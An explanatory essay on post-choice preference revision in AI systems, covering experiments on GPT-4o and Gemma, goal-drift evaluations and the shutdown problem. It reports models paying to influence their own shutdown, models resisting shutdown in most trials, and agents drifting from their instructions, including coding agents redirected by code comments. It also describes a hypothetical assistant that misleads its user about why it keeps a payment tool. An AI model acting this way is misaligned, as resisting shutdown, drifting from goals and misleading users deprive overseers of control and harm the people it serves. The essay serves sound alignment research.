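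The average change in θ is zero because the less likely action causes a larger change. When the agent chooses A 62% of the time, choosing A again raises θ by 0.38, whereas choosing B lowers it by 0.62. But this doesn't hold the agent at 50%. Its θ wanders and can stay near an extreme for a long time. Once the agent chooses A 99% of the time, it tries B only about once in a hundred choices, so the large decrease in θ rarely happens. If we trained many copies of this agent, about half would come to favour A and the other half B.

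The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline, such as the average reward, from R before each update. With a baseline of 1, both rewards become 0 and the agent stays at 50%. With a baseline of 2, the agent would become less likely to repeat whatever it had just chosen. Without a baseline, adding 10 to every reward would make each step eleven times as large, even though the two actions would still be equally good. Developers use policy-gradient methods to train language models, usually with some form of baseline because it makes training less erratic.

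An agent that has drifted to choosing A 99% of the time will seldom accept a swap to B, so the drift can protect it from a trader. But even without the drift, the same learning method will teach the agent to refuse swaps that cost it money if the trader's fees count against its reward during training.

### GPT-4o's essays about Putin

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word from the text so far, called its context. Its weights, the numbers set during training, normally stay fixed throughout a conversation, so a choice can affect the model's later answers in that conversation only through the context.

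In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) tested whether writing an essay about Vladimir Putin would change how OpenAI's GPT-4o rated him. They adapted the induced-compliance experiment, in which people argue against their own views. GPT-4o wrote a favourable essay in 50 conversations, a critical one in another 50, and one about the normal distribution in a further 50. The researchers then told it they were moving on to an unrelated task and asked it to rate Putin on four seven-point questions, using its broad knowledge and not the essay. Compared with its ratings after the essay on the normal distribution, its ratings were much higher after a favourable essay (d = 2.16) and much lower after a critical one (d = 1.80).

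In a second study of 900 conversations, the researchers ordered the model to write a particular essay in half the conversations. In the other half, they told the model it could choose freely, but that one kind of essay would be more useful to them. The table shows how far the model's ratings differed from those it gave after an essay on statistics.

| Essay | Model ordered to write it | Model told it could choose |
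|---|---|---|
| Favourable to Putin | 2.01 higher | 2.75 higher |
| Critical of Putin | 1.37 lower | 1.83 lower |

These values of d are much larger than the 0.40 from the pooled free-choice experiments with people. However, Lehr and colleagues' participants were repeated runs of one model, which probably vary less than people do, so a modest change in ratings could produce a very large d.

The model's ratings of Putin also moved a long way when it had no choice, so much of the effect comes from writing a favourable or critical essay. Offering a choice clearly shifted the ratings further after favourable essays. The extra shift after critical essays was smaller, and it was not statistically significant when the researchers used only the model's numerical ratings. They attribute the imbalance to a slight tendency for the offer of a choice to raise ratings of Putin whichever essay the model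 wrote. They also had another model, Claude 3.5, assess the essays, and found that differences in quality did not explain the effect of choice.

Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025) repeated the first study three times in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, but in some conversations they supplied the essay themselves. GPT-4o's ratings moved towards the essay whether the model or the researchers had written it, so the first study gives no reason to think that the model was defending its own behaviour.

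But Cummins and colleagues did not repeat the comparison between an order and a choice. They point out that small changes in wording can greatly alter a model's output, and the orders and the offers of a choice used different words. The warning is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why offering a choice strengthened both effects, as dissonance theory predicts. A better test would use many different wordings of each instruction. In *Reply to Cummins et al*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) answered that they had claimed only that GPT-4o mimics human dissonance, not that it is sentient, and offered new data against the criticism.

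Even if the offer of a choice does matter, the model's situation was unlike Ines's. The model accepted a request to write an essay and then rated a politician, without weighing two things it might have and giving one up.

### Whose answer was it?

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, provide better evidence that a model favours its own choices. They asked Gemma 3 12B, a fairly small model from Google, 2,000 questions about the latitude of cities, each with two possible answers. They then asked each question again, adding advice that supposedly came from another model. The advice could agree with the first answer, disagree with it or be blank, and the prompt stated how accurate the adviser was, from 50% to 100%. In half the conditions the prompt showed Gemma's first answer, and in the others the researchers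 replaced it with "xx".

Gemma changed its first answer 32.5% of the time when that answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible. When the answer was visible and the advice was blank, Gemma never changed it. When the advice disagreed with the answer, Gemma changed it 85.0% of the time if it was hidden and 39.2% if it was visible. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview also kept their first answers more often when those answers were visible.

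This design avoids the flaw that Chen found in free-choice experiments. The model had already answered the same questions in both conditions, so its earlier leanings can't explain the difference.

Kumaran and colleagues checked whether Gemma was just copying the answer it could see. They asked it which of two numbers was even, and sometimes replaced its first answer with the wrong one. Gemma abandoned the wrong answer 74.5% of the time but its own answer only 8.8% of the time, so it wasn't just copying. They also checked whether text in the context outweighs knowledge from training. The bias toward its first answer was about as strong when they invented the cities and listed their latitudes in the prompt.

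In another experiment, they told Gemma that the first answer had come from a different model. Gemma then changed the answer 31.3% of the time when it was hidden and 33.2% when it was visible, so seeing it no longer made a clear difference. This suggests that Gemma keeps an answer because the context presents it as Gemma's own. Cummins and colleagues found that it made no such difference who had written an essay, but essays, unlike a bare "a" or "b", contain arguments that could influence the ratings whoever wrote them.

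A trader might still talk Gemma out of its choice. When Gemma could not see its first answer, contrary advice changed its confidence in that answer 2.58 times as much as Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating on evidence, would justify. Supporting advice changed it by about the right amount. When Gemma could see its answer, it still overreacted to contrary advice by a factor of about two, after the researchers allowed for the boost in confidence from seeing the answer. The recruiter would do better to tell such a model that it had chosen badly than to wait for it to change its choice unprompted.

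*Confident but Conflicted* (2026) reports that four language models differed greatly in how easily they gave up a stated position when new evidence contradicted it, although clearly false claims had almost no effect on any of them.

A question about a city's latitude has a right answer, so Gemma's behaviour shows misplaced confidence in a belief rather than a growing preference for an option. Other evidence is more relevant to preferences. *Alleviating Choice Supportive Bias in LLM with Reasoning Dependency Generation* (2025) reports that Zhuang and colleagues found that language models misremember details in favour of an option they have chosen and rate its neutral features too favourably.

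### Simulated shoppers

Matyas, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change*, ran a version of Brehm's experiment in which Gemma 2, an older and smaller model, played the participants as characters in a staged scene. Each character rated three products, such as an air fryer and wireless earbuds, from 1 to 8, then chose one of two to take home and rated all three again. In hard choices, the first ratings of the two products were within a point of each other, and in easy choices they were at least three points apart.

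The researchers based three kinds of character on psychological theories. The Festinger character looked for conflicts among its attitudes, beliefs and actions, and picked a way to resolve them. The Aronson character, after the psychologist Elliot Aronson, did this only for conflicts that threatened its view of itself as moral and competent. The Bem character asked what kind of person it was, what situation it was in and what such a person would do. A minimal character used the language model without any of these steps. The table shows how much the chosen product's rating rose, averaged over 50 simulations for each kind of choice.

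| Character | Hard choice | Easy choice |
|---|---|---|
| Festinger | 1.18 | 0.15 |
| Aronson | 1.55 | 0.29 |
| Bem | 1.45 | -0.50 |
| Minimal | 0.20 | 0.02 |

The minimal character's rise of 0.20 could easily be due to chance, since the standard error was 0.14. The other characters' ratings rose clearly after hard choices, but this doesn't show that language models spontaneously come to prefer what they choose, because the researchers had written the theories into the characters' instructions. The Festinger character, for instance, was told that people usually rationalise what they have done instead of reversing it.

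Matyas and colleagues also adjusted the scene until the expected effects appeared. In early versions, characters worried about surveillance or criticised capitalism, and their ratings often didn't change as expected. The researchers then defined desirability as "net usefulness" and gave each character a memory of having no ethical concerns about the study. They also told the character before a hard choice that it faced a dilemma. They report these changes openly because their aim was to find out what each theory needs to work, and they attribute the effects to their design rather than to the language model.

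*Simulating Human Behavior with the Psychological-mechanism Agent* (2025) reports a similar result from simulating another classic dissonance experiment. The simulated people acknowledged their dissonance but did nothing about it until the researchers changed the prompts to let them choose an action to relieve it.

The minimal character's result is weak evidence in the other direction, because it comes from a single small model that many others now outperform. Matyas and colleagues also report only the chosen product's rating, not the full spread. They had no group that chose after both ratings, so even a clear rise would have been open to Chen's objection.

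There seems to be no published free-choice experiment on the leading models of 2026, although language models suit the method well. Researchers could copy a conversation after the first ratings, then have the model choose before rating again in one copy and rate again before choosing in the other. They could also edit the record to show a randomly selected option as the model's choice, much as experimenters used a card trick to swap the photographs people had chosen.

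### Are a model's preferences steady enough to revise?

A model's preference has to be fairly steady before anyone can tell that a choice has changed it. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested how steady such preferences are by asking 23 language models to choose between two outcomes at a time from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot. They asked about each pair in both orders and combined the answers. They then checked sets of three outcomes for cycles, where a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Cycles appeared less than 1% of the time in the largest models, compared with the 25% expected from random answers.

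Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, found almost no circular preferences when twelve models chose between investments that differed in expected return and risk. Changing the order of the options, or adding a third investment that was plainly worse than one of the others, could change how strongly a model preferred an investment. These changes affected which investment it picked only when it was close to indifferent.

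A trader who decides how to present the offers could exploit this. Suppose a model slightly favours whichever option comes first. The recruiter could list the clinic first when he wants the model to leave the hospital, then list the hospital first when he offers it back for $500 less. If the preference for the first option is worth more than $500, the model will accept both swaps even though its preferences aren't circular. Post-choice revision would prevent this only if it were stronger than the order effect.

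Models are less consistent when they choose between moral wrongs. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models, including GPT-5.2, which of two violations was worse. Each model answered twelve sets of questions, covering six levels of severity in two orders each. In 36 of the 60 sets, the model's choices agreed with a single ranking at least half the time for every pair. They agreed with a ranking at least 90% of the time in only 8 sets, 6 of which were GPT-5.2's.

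Reversing the order of the two violations gave a different ranking, or a different breakdown of the ranking, in 26 of 30 comparisons. Yet when the researchers averaged each model's answers, four of the five models appeared to have a consistent moral ranking. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the average ranking matched none of the rankings from the separate sets. Mazeika and colleagues also combined answers from both orders, so their low rate of circular preferences may make the models look steadier than they are in any one conversation. However, Wasson and colleagues had the models answer without reasoning first, and some models reach different conclusions when they can reason.

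In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) found that order and wording don't explain all of the models' circular preferences. They gave seven models repeated choices about moral dilemmas, jokes, city populations and the half-lives of atoms. In one dilemma, the model GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete. Even with the wording and order fixed, such circles were too common to be random errors around a single ranking.

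A mixture of several consistent rankings often predicted the choices better, as if the model used different rankings on different occasions. The number of rankings varied with the model and the topic. Gemma 4 31B seemed to have one ranking for moral dilemmas and about three for jokes. If this is right, a model might seem to have revised its preferences when it had not, because its first choice would stay in the context and might make later answers follow the same ranking.

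*Alignment Revisited* (2025) compared models' stated preferences with their choices, but had to leave out Claude because it mostly stayed neutral. That neutrality might reflect a preferential gap, or only training not to express opinions.

### When the conversation ends

The experiments on past choices did not change the models' weights. Kumaran and colleagues removed most of Gemma's tendency to keep an answer by replacing one letter with "xx". A trader could also remove the effect by starting a new conversation, which would contain no record of the model's earlier choices. If the model kept notes of its choices, the effect could carry over, but it would then depend on a reliable record, as the memory rule does.

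Training can change the preferences in a model's weights, and the change lasts from one conversation to the next. Buchanan and Foster trained a model to have a particular attitude to risk, and its choices then matched the target closely. Mazeika and colleagues trained a model towards the preferences of a citizens' assembly, which reduced its political bias, including in situations that the training had not covered. The researchers picked the new preferences in both cases, so these results don't show that a model's own choices change its preferences.

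A model's choices can affect its weights if its developers train it on what it did, as in policy-gradient training, which rewards the model for its own outputs. If two outputs earn the same reward and the baseline is slightly too low, training will reinforce whichever one the model happens to produce, and this small change to the weights will affect every later conversation. Developers could test for this effect by training several copies of a model from the same starting point, with two equally rewarded options, and checking whether the copies come to favour different ones.

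## Does revising preferences after choosing count as goal drift in an AI system?

Whether revising preferences after choosing counts as goal drift depends on what the system's goal specified about the options. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, judge goal drift by how far an agent's behaviour departs from its instructions, and make no claims about what happens inside the model. Revising preferences after a choice could cause such a departure, but a new preference on a matter the goal left open is not yet drift.

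### Filling, strengthening and reversing

Suppose a company's purchasing system can buy from a supplier with better parts or one with faster delivery, and it orders from the faster one. If it had no preference before and now prefers the faster supplier, it has filled a gap in its preferences. If it already slightly preferred that supplier and now chooses it even when the other's parts are far better, it has strengthened a preference. If it preferred the supplier with better parts, ordered from the faster one during a shortage, and now prefers the faster one, it has reversed a preference.

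| What a designer would ask | Filling a gap | Strengthening a preference | Reversing a preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was it foreseeable? | A favourite was, but not which one | Yes, including the direction | Only if the designer foresaw the shortage |
| Would the earlier agent have accepted it? | Probably, if it went no further | Not if it meant refusing better offers | No |
| Did the designer rely on the old preference? | Only if the system was meant to stay neutral | Yes, if its strength mattered | Almost certainly |

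The change is easy to undo if it exists only in a language model's context, but a change to the weights may need retraining.

It is harder to say whether the change is bounded, because filling a gap in someone's preferences usually also changes preferences they already had. Ines originally preferred the hospital to the clinic only if it came with a raise of more than $4,000. The shift of $2,500 that protected her from the recruiter put the clinic $5,000 ahead, so she would now need a raise of more than $9,000. A revision strong enough to close her gap also weakened her existing preference for the hospital at much higher pay.

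### An assistant that defends its pick

A woman who runs a small charity asks an AI assistant to handle online donations with whichever of two payment tools is better value. Both cost $40 a month and suit her equally well, so the assistant picks tool A at random. Suppose it revises its preferences by item, so that each choice raises the value it assigns to the chosen tool by $2 and lowers the value it assigns to the other by $2. If each monthly renewal counts as choosing A over B again, the assistant values A at $4 more than B after the first month and $12 more after the third.

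In the fourth month, B's price falls to $30. The assistant renews A, which costs the charity an extra $10 a month. If the price had fallen in the second month, the assistant would have switched. After a year, it would value A at $48 more than B and would turn down B even if it were free. When the woman asks whether she should switch, the assistant may tell her that A's reports are clearer, and she has no easy way to tell that this opinion came from the renewals.

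The assistant's first pick was not drift, because her instructions left the choice open. By the fourth month, it was acting against those instructions. Before it chose, it would have accepted a coin toss between the tools, but not a policy of ignoring a $10 saving.

The revision gave her nothing in return. The assistant was originally indifferent between the tools, so any switching fee would have made it refuse a pointless switch. A designer could limit A's lead to a few cents, so that it only broke ties, but a lead that small would not stop a money pump when the gap is as wide as Ines's.

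### Gaps that let people switch a system off

Some designers want an agent to keep some of its preferences incomplete. Thornley's shutdown problem is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, explains why Thornley thinks this is hard. Under certain conditions, an agent will try to prevent the pressing if it prefers what it expects to happen when the button stays unpressed, and will try to press the button if it prefers what it expects to happen when the button is pressed. An agent with complete preferences avoids both only if it is exactly indifferent, and a slight improvement to either outcome would end that indifference.

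In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) therefore propose training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length. A trajectory is everything the agent does and encounters until it shuts down. The agent would prefer a two-hour run that produces a good report to one that produces a bad report, but would have no preference between any two-hour run and any five-hour run. Thornley and colleagues define preference by behaviour, so lacking a preference means choosing at random.

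It would be bad if the agent also chose at random whether to resist shutdown. But an agent seldom knows how long it will run, so it chooses between lotteries over different running times. Thornley and colleagues argue that, given some further plausible conditions, an agent with these preference gaps would never give up anything it values to change the odds of a longer or shorter run.

*Towards shutdownable agents generalizing stochastic choice* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) tests this with problems like the following. A model has a 65% chance of an early shutdown, which would give its work a score of 3, and a 35% chance of a late one, which would give it a 9. The model can spend time on a script that cuts the chance of early shutdown to 25%, but its work would then score only 1 if the shutdown is early and 7 if it is late. The script raises the expected score from 5.1 to 5.5. The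 agent that Thornley wants would still refuse, because the script makes its work worse whether the shutdown comes early or late.

To produce the gap, Thornley and colleagues have an agent play the same simple game many times, collecting coins on a grid. A button on the grid delays the end of the game. In round i, a coin of value c earns a reward of

λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) · c/m,

where N is how often the agent has already chosen a game of this length, k is the number of possible lengths, m is the most it could collect in a game of this length, and λ is 0.9. If there are two lengths and the agent chose the long game in the first two rounds, a coin in the third earns 90% of the usual reward in another long game and 111% in a short one. The agent can't tell which round it is in, so it can't simply alternate. Its best policy is to pick a length at random and then collect as much as it can.

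This training is close to the opposite of post-choice revision, since it makes repeating a choice less rewarding. Thornley and colleagues measured neutrality on a scale where 0 means always choosing the same length and 1 means choosing each length half the time. Agents trained this way scored 0.99. Agents trained on the coins alone scored 0.20, because they nearly always pressed the button to reach a more valuable coin.

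### How revision could close the gap

An agent that has shut down makes no more choices in that run, so an agent that is still running has carried on every time it chose between stopping and carrying on. Revising its preferences to favour what it chose would therefore shift them only towards staying on, and it might then give something up to avoid shutdown.

Item revision might not close the gap Thornley proposes. It closed Ines's gap because that gap was only $4,000 wide. Under Thornley's proposal, no improvement to a long run, however large, is supposed to make the agent prefer it to a short one, so only a revision that gave the agent a preference about length itself would close the gap.

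In a trained system, however, the gap is just a roughly even chance of choosing each length, and training that reinforces past actions can make those chances uneven. The policy-gradient agent that chose the same action five times in a row then had an 83% chance of choosing it again, which would lower its neutrality from 1 to about 0.66. At 99%, its neutrality would be 0.08. Thornley and colleagues think a moderate bias would probably be safe. They compare such an agent to someone who decides by tossing a biased coin. That person would be foolish to pay to bias the coin further, since they could simply choose instead of tossing it.

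Language models are still far from the behaviour Thornley wants. In October 2026, Cullen and colleagues replaced some of their earlier results after finding that the order of the options had partly caused them. The table shows how often four models paid to influence their shutdown in the new tests.

| Model | Trained on task scores alone | Trained with the penalty for repeating a length |
|---|---|---|
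| Qwen3-14B | 87.0% | 67.7% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98.4% | 93.4% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86.1% | 66.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94.4% | 75.4% |

The penalty helped every model, more so when influencing shutdown brought only a small gain. Even with the penalty, all four paid in at least about two thirds of cases. The models answered each problem separately, so the tests don't show whether the effect would last over a long series of a model's own choices.

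Thorstad objects that the gap makes agents give up too much. A neutral agent presses the button that delays shutdown only half the time, however many more coins it could collect by pressing it. Thornley and colleagues accept this loss in their games because they think an agent with a preference about how long it runs might resist shutdown. A designer who expected agents to obey clear shutdown requests anyway would have less reason to want the gap, or to worry that an agent might close it by revising its preferences.

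### Wentworth's worry about the first choice

Wentworth's objection to Petersen's rule is that an agent that has settled on a plan acts as though it preferred that plan. This objection would apply to the shutdown gap even if the agent never revised its preferences. Suppose one acceptable plan ends with someone pressing the shutdown button and another doesn't. Wentworth fears that an agent that has settled on the second plan will stop its operators from pressing the button. On this view, safety depends on whether the agent will spend resources to influence whether the button is pressed.

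Petersen agrees that having both plans available at the start isn't enough to make an agent safe. Thornley's proposal adds conditions on how the agent chooses between lotteries, and the gap in the agent's preferences is meant to support those conditions. An agent that considers both outcomes acceptable has no reason to make either more likely.

Another commenter pursued the objection with the example of an agent that can trade A for B and then B for A+. If somebody presses the button in B but not in A or A+, the agent has a reason to manipulate the button to reach A+. Petersen replied that the rule allows the agent to stop at B or go on to A+, and gives it no reason to favour either. That doesn't fully answer the objection, because the agent still has to trade away A. Petersen also acknowledged not having formally worked out how the rule would combine with the rest of Thornley's proposal.

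Petersen's earlier reply was that an agent which picks one option may pick the other next time. That reply would not protect an agent that revises its preferences after choosing, because the revision would lead it to favor the same option again.

### What have researchers measured?

Researchers have measured goal drift in language models several times, but none of these evaluations isolates a model's own past choices as the cause.

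Arike and colleagues had four models manage a simulated investment fund. They used the system prompt (a developer's standing instructions to a model) to instruct each model either to maximise profits or to minimise the emissions of the companies it invested in. The models then read news articles and e-mails in favour of the other goal. The researchers scored drift from 0 (none) to 1 (the maximum possible). When the prompt simply stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 with the profit goal and from 0.25 to 0.37 with the emissions goal. A more forceful prompt reduced drift significantly in every case.

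In another test, the models first pursued profit as a temporary step and then had to return to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a first phase of 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never drifted in what it bought, even after 64 steps. The models were generally worse at selling the stocks they already held than at buying the right new ones. This could be attachment to past choices or a tendency to leave things as they are.

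Arike and colleagues then replaced the models' messages from the first phase with random strings. The models drifted more afterwards when the context contained more of these strings. Random strings express no preference that a model could adopt, so this result suggests that drift can come from copying a pattern. However, most of the correlations supporting that explanation were not statistically significant.

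Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, ran similar tests on newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B. These barely drifted over 30 steps under pressure alone. But when the researchers had them take over from a GPT-4o mini that had already drifted, several continued in the same direction. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini reliably returned to the original goal. Most models recovered much better in a simulated emergency room, where they had to rank patients.

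The test closest to post-choice revision used each model's own history. After a model had pursued profit for 15 steps, Menon and colleagues rewrote the system prompt to make low emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch, while the GPT and Gemini models switched, as did Claude when it could reason first. Menon and colleagues had suspected that models might drift more after reading their own messages, but they did not repeat this test with another model's history. They also couldn't tell whether the models that failed had missed the new instruction or ignored it.

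The experiments with borrowed histories put another model's actions where the model's own would normally be, much as experimenters in the card trick handed people a face they hadn't chosen. A model that continues the drift might be defending what it takes to be its own choices, or just copying them, so these experiments don't settle the question either. To find out, researchers could give a model the same history twice, labelled once as its own and once as another model's, as in the experiment with Gemma's answers.

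*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) found that the direction of drift often depends on values a model already has. The researchers gave three coding agents twelve consecutive tasks with instructions that favoured one value over another, and put arguments for the other value in the code comments. When the instructions put efficiency first and the comments argued for security, GPT-5 mini broke its instructions in every run by the ninth task. It did not drift in the same way when the researchers swapped the two values. Agents that only came to prefer what they had been doing would have become more obedient over time. However, Saebo and colleagues did only limited work on causes, and an agent's first violation might still have made the next one more likely.

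### Does approving of one's choices make correction harder?

Thornley's shutdown problem is part of a broader aim that Soares and colleagues set out in 2015, to build "corrigible" agents. According to Thorstad, they wanted such an agent to tolerate or help its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off, avoid deceiving them, tend to repair broken safety measures, and preserve their ability to correct it later.

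An agent that comes to prefer what it has done seems likely to fail to meet this standard. Each renewal made the charity's assistant harder to persuade to give up tool A, so the longer its user waited to correct it, the more it would resist.

An agent that approves of whatever state it is in would also approve of its state after a correction, so it wouldn't try to reverse the correction. But before the correction, the same tendency makes the agent content to stay as it is. And an agent that has been shut down can't come to approve of the shutdown, because it isn't running.

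Post-choice revision may not even bring that late approval, because it follows from the agent's own choices. The women to whom Brehm simply gave an article did not come to like it more, and an agent might likewise not come to approve of a change that someone else made to it. Approval might be more likely if the user asked the agent to make the change itself. If the assistant obeyed and ordered tool B, that would count as choosing B, and three monthly orders would cancel the $12 lead A had built up.

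Menon and colleagues warn that agents that resist drift may also resist correction. An agent whose goals shift easily is easier for its designer to redirect, but also for anyone else who can give it text to read. Saebo and colleagues, for example, redirected agents with comments in code.

Thorstad points out that an agent can want one thing and still prefer to do another when asked. A dog that would like to eat something off the pavement may drop it on command. Similarly, the assistant could prefer tool A and still switch when its user tells it to. Thorstad cites an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which three leading models resisted shutdown 88% to 95% of the time while working through maths problems. An instruction to allow shutdown reduced this to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4.

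Revising preferences would matter most if it changed how the agent responds to correction. Obeying and refusing a correction are both choices, so an agent that came to prefer whatever it had chosen would become more likely to obey each time it obeyed and more likely to refuse each time it refused. Its designers would therefore have good reason to test its first responses to correction before letting it learn from them.
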